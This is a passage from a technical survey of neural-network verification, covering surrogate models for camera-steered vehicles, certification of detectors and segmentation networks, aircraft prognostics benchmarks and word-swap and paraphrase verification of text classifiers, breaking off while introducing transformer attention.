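Engineers have equations for the motion of a vehicle steered by camera images and know every weight in its network, but they have no equation for the camera. To prove properties of the whole control loop, researchers replace the camera with a surrogate that produces an image for any vehicle state and that a verifier can analyse.

### An aircraft on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A camera on its right wing films the runway, and software shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates the cross-track position p, which is the distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway. A fixed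 rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

With both angles in degrees, an aircraft that is 5 m off the centre line and pointing straight ahead steers back by 3.7 degrees.

The surrogate is a conditional GAN trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200 m stretch of runway. Its generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator and then a simpler ReLU network to imitate it, because most verifiers needed the simpler kind. Joining this network to the controller gives one network with four inputs.

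They divided the possible states, 22 m by 60 degrees, into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the lowest and highest steering angles over all its states and all latent values. The equations of motion turned these into a box of possible next states, and every cell the box touched counted as reachable.

This produced two guarantees for the surrogate system. First, an aircraft that starts at any cross-track position on the runway stays on the runway, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The undecided states on the runway are near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. Second, for all starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line. That region is invariant, so the aircraft then stays in it.

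Training used latent values from −1 to 1, but the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8 because the generator often produced strange artefacts near the limits. This leaves out 36% of the latent square. To check that the generator still covered the real images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could generate. This is a useful test of whether the generator learned its training data, but it does not cover new images, other weather or a real camera.

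A later VNN-COMP benchmark, LinearizeNN, tests a different property of the joined network. Reachability analysis is easier with linear formulas than with a network, so Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak approximated the network with a set of them, each for one part of the input space. The verifier has to prove that the network's output N(x) stays within a fixed margin of the formula:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper margin.

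Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all 60 instances in 2026, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Kaulen's minimal program completed only 14 of the proofs. These proofs justify using the formulas in place of the network, but determining whether the aircraft stays on the runway still requires an analysis of the loop.

### How overestimates accumulate

Each step of that analysis starts from the overestimate left by the step before. Suppose the bounds add an error of 0.1 at every step and the motion stretches the existing error by 5%. After n steps the total is

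0.1 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) / 0.05,

which is about 3.3 after 20 steps and 12 after 40. Without the stretching it would be 2 and 4.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found two sources of error in the taxiing analysis. First, the analysis treats the heading and the steering angle as independent within a cell, so it combines the largest heading error with the steering angle that increases it most, although the controller steers the other way. Second, it rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step.

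Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by analysing the network and the equations of motion together. They reduce the second by unrolling the loop, treating two or more steps as one larger network and rounding only at the end. Starting from a single cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two steps, the joint analysis reached 40, and joint analysis with unrolling reached 25. The final region around the centre line shrank from 661 cells to 383 with joint analysis, and to 240 when unrolling was added.

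Rounding distorted the results much more in their second test, in which a car has to brake for a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle, up to 60 m, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells that each span 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The network updates the brakes 20 times per second. A car moving at 0.3 m/s travels 1.5 cm between updates, but rounding can put it in the next cell, up to 60 cm closer. After enough steps, even an almost stationary car 60 m away appears to crash.

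As a result, the one-step method could not prove any cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes starting from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more than three steps made the combined network too slow to verify.

Updating the brakes less often made the controller easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings. Only 7.4% of cells remained undecided with ten updates per second, and 3.5% with five. But the number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 1.7% and 4.4%, respectively, so an engineer who chose the controller with the most proofs would have chosen a slightly worse one.

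Smaller cells also help. If halving a cell's width halves the error added at each step, the total error in the example above reaches 3.3 after about 30 steps rather than 20. But halving the width in every dimension produces four times as many cells for two state variables and 16 times as many for four. The analysis must follow each cell through the whole period, so it matters which cells a program splits and in which direction.

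### Drawing the image with a formula

Simple scenes can be modelled without a learned surrogate. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat an image as a stack of cut-outs that move separately. For example, in the acrobot, a swinging arm with two links, the first link's cut-out rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates by its own angle and also moves with the end of the first.

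DeepG, the method that encloses each pixel of a rotating image between two lines, does the same here for each cut-out and for its mask α, which marks the pixels it covers. The program then layers the cut-outs. For a single one, each pixel is

α × cut-out + (1 − α) × background.

CROWN carries the resulting bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to give the next set of states.

The table shows how long it took to bound the image at one time step, in seconds.

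| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The computation took only 7 to 36 times as long for images with a hundred times as many pixels. The reachable sets were still informative after several steps but kept widening, especially for the acrobot's second link. Estornell and colleagues do not report what share of starting states they could certify.

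The guarantee is deterministic, and for a simulator that draws its images this way, the surrogate exactly matches the images the controller receives. For a real camera, someone would still have to show that the formula matches its images. A street with trees, reflections and pedestrians does not divide into a few rigid cut-outs, so the method suits simulators much better than roads.

### One image for each state

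Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, return to a learned surrogate but remove its latent inputs. Their network takes only the state and outputs a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image. They argue that because a GAN's latent inputs have no physical meaning, the verifier has to cover many images that no camera would take.

Training gives more weight to the pixels that affect the controller. To find them, a program hides one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the controller's action changes. A second penalty applies when the controller reacts differently to the generated image and the real one. Making this penalty much larger hardly improved the actions but made the images far less accurate, because it fitted the surrogate to one controller rather than to the camera. A surrogate trained this way needs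 new tests whenever the controller changes.

The surrogate without latents had a squared image error 3 to 17 times lower than a GAN's, and its bounds on the safety margin were 2 to 69 times narrower. Three of the four test systems are simple games in which the state fully determines the image, so removing the latents loses nothing. The fourth is a braking car in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a road, the camera image at a given distance differs between noon and dusk, and a surrogate with one image per state cannot represent both. Part of the improvement for the braking car could therefore come from covering fewer conditions.

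Geng and colleagues also choose more carefully where to split cells. They run 1,000 simulations and fit a statistical model that predicts the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states. If an undecided cell seems to straddle this boundary, the program splits the cell across it. For any other undecided cell, the program tries halving each state variable in turn, simulates the system from the centre of each half and compares the controller's actions along the two runs. It then splits the cell along the variable for which the actions differ most.

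In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the property concerns only the pole's angle, and the image does not show the cart's speed. But speed affects where the cart appears in later images and therefore what the controller does. The action-guided rule made 34% of its splits on speed. A rule based only on the property made 6% of its splits on speed and left 63% of the starting set undecided.

The table shows the share of each starting set certified within the time limit on an ordinary processor. All runs cover 20 steps, and both columns use the same statistical model to decide which cells to check first.

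| System | State variables | Time limit | Splitting every variable | Action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 400 s | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 79.6% | 95.7% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 800 s | 78.1% | 91.8% |
| Braking in CARLA | 4 | 800 s | 19.5% | 44.5% |

These shares include starts that the verifier proved to violate the property, so 44.5% is not the share of safe starts. The braking test also covers a narrow range. The car starts 6 to 8 m from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 m/s and must get within 3.5 m of it in two seconds or less without hitting it. The other two variables are brake strength and the car's deceleration without braking.

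The simulations only determine what to split and what to check first. Every verdict comes from sound bounds, so the guarantee is deterministic, but it applies only to the surrogate. Geng and colleagues found that the surrogate system's path deviated from the real simulator's by an average of less than 1% of the state range in the three games and 4.5% in the braking test.

### A surrogate with a movable sun

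Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, bring back the variation between images but tie it to a physical quantity. For colour images of the braking scene, their surrogate has one latent input, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The distance determines the layout of the image. The sun's height then rescales and shifts whole channels of the network, which changes the appearance but mostly preserves the layout. The surrogate has only 28,591 parameters and trains in 30 seconds.

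The verifier first searches for crashes by simulation and then follows the remaining cells forwards in time, splitting them where necessary. If that fails, it also works backwards from crashes to find the states that could lead to them. If, at some moment, the set of states found by going forwards contains none of those states, the car is safe.

They tested the verifier on two versions of Cai and colleagues' braking problem. For the grey-image version, they used Cai and colleagues' GAN as the surrogate, and for the colour version, they used their own GAN.

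| Surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new verifier therefore settled the grey version completely. The backward analysis produced 3,774 of the proofs. Unrolling, which had helped Cai and colleagues so much, produced only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. They have not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the colour version, and they estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

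The thousands of crashes are weak evidence about the controller's quality. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could stop in time from about 32% of the states in the grid, and the verifier found crashes in 35% of the cells. A cell also counts as a crash if even one state in it fails.

The colour result applies to a simpler controller than the one Cai and colleagues released. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original's attention-based distance estimator with a convolutional network, which was less accurate but much easier to verify. Its average error was 38 cm, compared with 17 cm for an attention network of the original size. In a test with 10 GPU-hours for each version, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention network.

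The proofs hold for every height of the sun, even if it changes at every step. They do not cover rain, other traffic or a different town. The surrogate also makes sizeable errors under the conditions it models. On new images from the simulator, the typical error per colour value was about 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. The GAN's error was about 49, but the comparison favours the world model, which received the correct height of the sun for each image and had trained on other drives recorded in the same way.

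### From the surrogate to the real camera

All of these methods give deterministic guarantees for the surrogate system, and none of them proves anything about a real vehicle.

| Approach | Source of the images | Variation at a fixed state | Evidence about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | GAN | Two latent numbers without a set meaning | Distance from training images to the nearest generated image |
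| Estornell and colleagues | Formula | None | None for a real camera |
| Geng and colleagues | Learned network | None | Errors in images, actions and paths |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Learned network | Height of the sun | Errors on new simulated images |

Path errors are the most useful of these measurements, because a wrong pixel is harmless if the vehicle still goes where the surrogate predicts. Geng and colleagues suggest turning them into a statistical bound. For example, a verifier might prove that the surrogate car always stops with at least 0.5 m to spare. If the real car then stayed within 0.5 m of the predicted path from 300 randomly chosen starts, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that it would avoid a collision from at least 99% of such starts in conditions like those of the test drives. Nobody has yet done this for the systems above.

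### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes the same kind of argument for AI systems in general, including very powerful ones. It requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

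The taxiing study is a small example of the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The generator and the equations of motion form the world model, the specification is to stay within 10 m of the centre line, and the reachability analysis serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give high assurance, because a system may fail in a situation that nobody tested. They also allow for weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

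Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that an AI could not help cause a pandemic, for example, would require a mathematical description of biology and human behaviour far more detailed than any that exists. The camera studies support his first point, because even for a 32 by 32 image of one simulated road, the gap between the model and the camera still has to be measured.

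One reply is that the model can be deliberately broad, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. Letting the sun take any height is a modest example. But every added possibility widens the bounds and lengthens the computation. If the obstacle were a moving car and its speed became a third state variable with 100 intervals, the colour braking problem would need about 360,000 GPU-hours instead of 3,600, assuming the same computing time per cell. Better splitting could lower that figure considerably, but a street has far more than three quantities that matter.

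The specification is also unusually simple in these cases, because a collision can be defined as a distance of zero. No comparable formula exists for "do not harm people" when an AI gives advice or writes software.

The most direct attempt to develop the proposal has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal, also co-wrote the study with the movable sun. That study has all three components for a camera-steered car, though only for one manoeuvre in a simulator. AI coding agents are making verifiers quicker to build, as Vibecheck showed, but the verifier is only one of the three components, and the weakest in the camera studies is the world model.

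## Object detection and image segmentation

The braking controllers in the previous section reduce each camera image to a single distance. Most vehicles also need to know what is in front of them and where it is. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel.

The usual robustness property, that the label does not change, has no direct equivalent for object detection or image segmentation. Requiring the whole output to stay exactly the same would be too strict, because it does no harm if a box moves by a tenth of a pixel or one pixel at the edge of a tree changes from "tree" to "sky". A useful specification therefore has to state which changes matter.

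### Four properties and one pedestrian

Each of these properties must hold for every image x′ in the perturbation set S(x):

- Detection: at least one box has the right class and a confidence above a threshold.
- Localisation: at least one such box also overlaps the true box by a minimum amount. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.
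- Pixel stability: at least a minimum share of the pixels keep the label they had in x.
- Class overlap: for a given class, the IoU between the pixels with that label and the pixels that truly belong to the class stays above a minimum.

Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 10 pixels wide and 20 high in a 100-by-100-pixel image. On a changed version of this image, a detector returns a "pedestrian" box of the right size with confidence 0.9, but 5 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 100 pixels and together cover 300, so the IoU is 0.33. A segmentation network labels all 200 pedestrian pixels as road and leaves the other 9,800 labels unchanged.

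| Property | Requirement | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Confidence of at least 0.5 | 0.9 | Pass |
| Localisation | IoU of at least 0.5 | 0.33 | Fail |
| Pixel stability | At least 95% of pixels unchanged | 98% | Pass |
| Class overlap for "pedestrian" | IoU of at least 0.5 | 0 | Fail |

A car that relied on the second network would not see the pedestrian, although the network is 98% stable.

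Localisation is easy to check once a verifier has limits on the edges of a box, though tight limits are hard to get. Suppose each edge of the pedestrian's box can be off by at most one pixel. The IoU falls as an edge moves away from its true position in either direction, so the worst case has every edge at one of its two limits, and there are only 16 combinations to check. The lowest IoU is 0.72, when all four edges move inwards and the box shrinks from 10 by 20 pixels to 8 by 18.

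Neither detection property forbids extra boxes, so a detector could satisfy both and still report obstacles that do not exist. A property proved for the network's raw output can also fail once other software processes that output. Detectors usually produce several boxes for one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes those that overlap it heavily. If a well-placed box has a confidence of 0.8 and a badly placed neighbour has 0.9, this step may delete the well-placed one. The car would then receive only the badly placed box, even though a localisation proof about the raw output would still be correct.

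### Detectors in the 2026 competition

One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2, a widely used object detector, that the α,β-CROWN team simplified for verification. The team replaced the backbone, which extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network and reduced the input to 52 by 52 pixels. The network divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 845 in total. Each box has 25 numbers for its position, size, confidence and class scores, so the output has 125 × 13 × 13 numbers.

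The property requires that, under any pixel noise up to a fixed limit, the network still detects the same object in at least one box with a confidence above a threshold. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark sets no minimum overlap with the true box and checks the raw output, before non-maximum suppression.

A verifier can prove this property by finding one box whose confidence stays high throughout the perturbation set. A counterexample has to make every suitable box fail at once, which is harder when there are many boxes. This may be why no tool found a counterexample to any of the 72 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of them, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. Kaulen's minimal program proved only 8, but it ran without a graphics processor and took about two minutes per proof, so its score is weak evidence that the other instances require splitting.

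Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds, and the slower ones took four to seven. Every tool failed on the other six instances, although the time limit averaged five minutes, so a somewhat longer limit probably would not have helped much.

A second detector benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, covers traffic signs. Its effective input dimension is only two, so verifiers can split the inputs directly. Four tools settled all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for the other 28.

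The benchmark from Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, is much closer to the size of a practical detector. Its network has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, about as many as the colour values in a 640 by 640 image. The benchmark has six instances and a total time budget of six hours. The results list four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, as solving all six, but every solution is a counterexample. A gradient search can find these without computing any bounds, so the results are no evidence that any verifier can prove a property of a detector this large. The exact property is unclear because Ladner and colleagues are still waiting for a description of the benchmark.

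### Certifying a million pixels in one pass

Deterministic verifiers have handled only small segmentation networks. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) avoid a search by building the network from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They adapted DeepLabV3, a common convolutional network for segmentation, and trained it on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

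The gap between a pixel's two highest class scores gives that pixel a certified radius R, as it does for a whole image in classification. Simply counting the pixels with a radius above ε would be too pessimistic, because an attacker has to share one change to the image among all the pixels. The Lipschitz constant limits the combined change to all scores at all pixels. The scores of different pixels are separate parts of the output, so the squares of their changes add up. An attacker with a total budget of ε can change the labels of a group of pixels only if

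R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε².

Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. Three radii are below 0.1, so an attacker might be able to change the label of any one of those pixels. But the squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.0061, and adding the third brings the sum to 0.0125, which exceeds the limit of ε² = 0.01, so at most two labels can change at once. For a full image, a program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares until they exceed ε². Pixels that are already wrong have a radius of zero.

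The same calculation can be reversed to show that changing three of the four labels would take a budget of at least √0.0125, or about 0.11. Massena and colleagues also apply the calculation to the network's labels for the original image instead of the true labels. This produces a certificate of pixel stability, which a vehicle could compute for new images while driving.

The table compares the method with SegCertify, which applies randomised smoothing to segmentation and has a 0.1% chance of error per image. SegCertify can decline to label a pixel, which counts as a mistake in the comparison.

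| ℓ2 radius | Method | Forward passes | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

Massena and colleagues describe their method as about 600 times faster. But most of the minute SegCertify takes seems to go on statistics. Adding 20 passes at radius 0.1 took 2.3 seconds, and adding 60 at radius 0.17 took 3.0, so 80 passes should take between four and nine seconds. The rest is probably the statistical test for each of a million pixels. For a given number of passes, the test depends only on how many noisy copies agree on the pixel's label, so a program could look up the result in a short table. Massena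 and colleagues' method would then be less than 100 times faster, though it would still be the only one of the two fast enough to run while driving.

When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on 128 by 128 pixel photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to do better. SegCertify's higher accuracy in the table is therefore probably due to its more accurate, unconstrained base network. When trained only for accuracy, the Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 labelled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, with an average IoU of 52% over all classes. The ordinary version achieved 94.4% and 65%. This Lipschitz version was still too fragile to certify usefully, so the certified network gives up more accuracy.

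The certified radius is also very small. A Cityscapes image at this size has 3.1 million colour values. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 covers a change of one step out of 255 in about 650 of them. Covering a change of two steps in every value would require a radius of 13.9.

Even at this radius, high pixel accuracy can hide the failure in the pedestrian example. Massena and colleagues certified these minimum IoUs for the class "person".

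| ℓ2 radius | Certified IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

An attacker can lower the IoU by removing the label from people or by adding it elsewhere, and because people occupy few pixels, a small number of changes has a large effect. The figures are lower limits and a real attack might do less damage. But at a radius where the method certifies more than four fifths of all pixels, it cannot rule out that the network loses nearly every person. (Massena and colleagues do not say whether both results come from the same trained network.)

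They also tested a network that marks polyps, abnormal growths in the bowel, in images from an endoscope. The property limits the false-negative rate, the share of polyp pixels the network misses. At radius 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that this share is at most 61%, and at 0.3 the limit rises to 87%. A surgeon could get the result in 0.05 seconds, but the guarantee is too weak to rely on.

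### Conformal inference step by step

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, take a different approach that works with any segmentation network. They sample altered images, observe the outputs and use conformal inference, a statistical method, to predict where further outputs will fall. In its basic form, the method has four steps:

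1. Choose a perturbation set and a probability distribution over it, such as uniform random noise in every pixel.
2. Draw m altered images, run the network on each and summarise each output in one number, its nonconformity score. This could be the largest deviation of any class score at any pixel from its typical value.
3. Sort the m scores and take the one at rank ℓ, near the top, as a threshold.
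4. Predict that the score of a new altered image from the same distribution will not exceed the threshold.

With 199 samples, a new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 200th, so it has a 99% chance of being at or below the 198th smallest of the original scores. This argument requires no assumptions about the network.

The 99% is an average over all possible sets of samples, and an unlucky set could give a threshold that is too low. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state the guarantee in two levels: with a given confidence, at least a given share of new images stay within the threshold. For 1,000 samples and the 999th score, a share of 99% fails only if at most one of the 1,000 samples lies in the worst 1% of the distribution. The probability of that is

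0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0005,

so the confidence is 99.95%.

A single threshold on the largest deviation limits every class score at every pixel at once, which avoids the need for a separate test at each pixel. If each of a million such tests had a 0.1% chance of error, the usual bound on the chance of any error, which adds up the individual chances, would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. A pixel counts as robust if the original class's lower limit is above the upper limits of all other classes, non-robust if this is true of a different class, and unknown otherwise.

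These limits form a box, which is usually far too large because the outputs of different pixels vary together. An earlier version of the method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the original. A verifier computed the small network's reachable set, so conformal inference had to bound only the difference between the two networks. The imitation had to be accurate, and this version could handle only sparse ℓ∞ changes. When Hashemi and colleagues altered more pixels, or whole images, the verifier ran out of time or memory.

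Their replacement, the clipping block, needs no training. It encloses sampled outputs in a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The surrogate is the original network followed by a step that moves any output outside the hull back to it. Its outputs always lie in the hull, so the reachable set is known without a verifier. Conformal inference then bounds how far the original network's outputs fall outside the hull. For most altered images this distance should be small or zero, which gives much tighter limits than the plain box.

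Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on street scenes from CamVid and Cityscapes and on two kinds of medical image. They report that it is substantially less conservative than earlier techniques.

### What an attacker could still do

The conformal guarantee covers images drawn at random from the chosen distribution, but it allows exceptions, and an attacker can search for one. Hashemi and colleagues call the images in the perturbation set adversarial examples, but unlike a certificate from randomised smoothing, the guarantee does not show that the network withstands an adversary.

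The difference is very large when many pixels can vary. Suppose a score is the sum of all d colour values, and each value can change by up to ε. Uniform random changes mostly cancel, so the sum's standard deviation is only ε√(d/3). An attacker who raises every value by ε changes the sum by εd, which is √(3d) times as much. For a Cityscapes image with 3.1 million values, this factor is 3,072. Sampling would practically never produce a change a hundredth as large as the attacker's, so the method could correctly report over 99% coverage for a network that an attacker can defeat immediately.

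Conformal inference is better suited to sensor noise or changes in lighting that nobody controls, if the samples follow the distribution the camera encounters in use. It is also more informative when only a few quantities vary. If the only change is a uniformly random amount of darkening, an exception rate of 1% means the prediction can fail on at most 1% of the range. An engineer could then search for that part by testing a fine grid of darkening levels, which would be impossible if three million values varied independently.

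### Properties for aircraft equipment

Aircraft engineers also need properties for networks that output a number. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark for networks that predict remaining useful life, which is how long a component such as a bearing, pump or engine will keep working. Airlines could use these predictions to replace parts as needed instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could receive them during flight.

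The three convolutional networks in the benchmark take 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings over a window of time. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the prediction stays acceptable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40%.
- Monotonicity: shifting inputs in one direction by 5 to 20% moves the prediction only in the expected direction. For example, stronger vibration should not lengthen a bearing's predicted life.
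- If-then rules: if the inputs lie in given ranges, the predicted life lies in a given range.

The first two are local because they start from a particular test example. This makes monotonicity simpler to verify, because the prediction for the original example is a fixed number and the verifier only has to analyse one run of the network. The monotonicity rules for ACAS Xu compare two runs. But the proof does not compare altered inputs with each other, so the prediction could still rise and fall within the range.

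Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Current verifiers therefore have little trouble with networks of this size (at most 262,000 parameters).

Certification requires more than solving such instances. According to the benchmark's description, developers of safety-critical aircraft functions must use high-assurance design and verification methods to get the authorities' approval. The description also calls checking a trained model's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the model has no unintended functions, citing *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a 2023 report by Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

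Local proofs alone cannot establish this, because they leave gaps between the chosen examples. If-then rules can close such gaps, as the ACAS Xu rules do within their regions. To use them as certification evidence, engineers would have to show that the regions together cover the component's operating conditions and that the permitted outputs are narrow enough to exclude dangerous predictions. The upper limit on predicted remaining life matters most for safety, because an overestimate could leave a worn part in service, while an underestimate mainly costs money.

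## Text classifiers, transformers and language models

Text changes by whole letters and words, whereas a pixel can brighten by any amount. There are therefore finitely many sentences of a given length, but usually far too many to check one by one.

### Word swaps

If a film review has 20 words and each has five synonyms, there are six choices at each position, counting the original word, and 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions of the review. Testing them all at a million versions per second would take 116 years.

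A language network first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. In 2019, groups led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang used interval bound propagation on these numbers to certify text classifiers against word swaps. At each position, the method finds the lowest and highest value of every embedding number across the six permitted words. These ranges form one box per position, and the 20 boxes contain every version of the review. A single pass of interval bounds covers all the versions, so the computation grows with the number of words instead of the number of possible sentences.

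The boxes also contain points that match no word. Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box around them is a square that includes (1, 1). If the network adds the two coordinates, the three words give at most 1, but the box allows 2. Their convex hull, the triangle with the words at its corners, would give the exact maximum. If the network sums over 20 such positions, the boxes allow a total of 40, but the true maximum is 20.

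The extra points can prevent a proof but cannot make a certificate false. The synonym list is a more serious weakness. "Cool" can replace "cold" in a weather report, but the same swap in a film review can turn criticism of a performance into praise. A classifier can be certified against this swap only if it ignores the difference in meaning. Single-word swaps also don't cover paraphrases that change a sentence's word order or length.

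### Boxes around paraphrases

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP covers paraphrases of whole sentences. One of its two datasets contains questions that people might ask a chatbot to find out whether it is human, which the chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The other contains medical questions. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the benchmark's creators turned each sentence into a verification problem in four steps:

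1. They produced variants of the sentence by changing letters and words, and by having a language model called Vicuna rephrase it.
2. Sentence-BERT, a network that represents a whole sentence as one vector, embedded the sentence and its variants. Each embedding in the benchmark has 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. They asked the verifier to prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label at every point in the box.

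Of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 418 and found counterexamples in 662. Kaulen's minimal program found the same 662 counterexamples but completed only 161 of the proofs.

Each of the 662 counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers, and usually no sentence has exactly that embedding, so they do not show that the classifier misreads 662 sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch between regions of numbers and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. The shape of the box adds to the problem, because the convex hull of ten sentences has at most nine dimensions and so takes up none of the 30-dimensional box's volume, just as a sheet with no thickness takes up none of a room's.

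A box can also be too small to contain new paraphrases. Suppose it encloses n paraphrases and the 30 numbers in their embeddings vary independently. A further paraphrase from the same source stays within the range of one number if its value is neither the lowest nor the highest of the n + 1 values, which has a probability of (n − 1)/(n + 1). The probability that it stays within all 30 ranges is that fraction to the power of 30, which is 0.2% for a box around ten paraphrases and 55% for a box around a hundred. The numbers in real embeddings are not independent, so these percentages only illustrate how easily a new paraphrase can fall outside the box.

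A larger region contains more new wordings but is harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off with norm balls around single sentences. Boxes around paraphrases contained more new wordings and were easier to verify, partly because their size was more suitable and partly because their shape followed the sentences more closely. Rotating the boxes improved the fit further. Training the classifier on the worst points found inside such boxes made more of them verifiable without reducing the share of new wordings they contained.

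Some boxes contain sentences that belong to the other class. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a box contains both sentences, a valid proof can guarantee a wrong answer. Casadio and colleagues suggest filtering the paraphrases with human judgement and automatic similarity measures, and reporting how often such errors remain.

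The proofs in safeNLP cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that computes the embeddings. Analysing how a change in the text affects the embedding would require bounds on a transformer, the type of network used in Sentence-BERT and almost all current language models.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each. Its attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes three new vectors from each token's vector, called the query q, the key k and the value v. To update token i, it calculates a score for every token j and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

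score aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, weight sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(aᵢ₁) + exp(aᵢ₂) + …),

where d is the length of the query. The head's output is the average of the values v, weighted by s.

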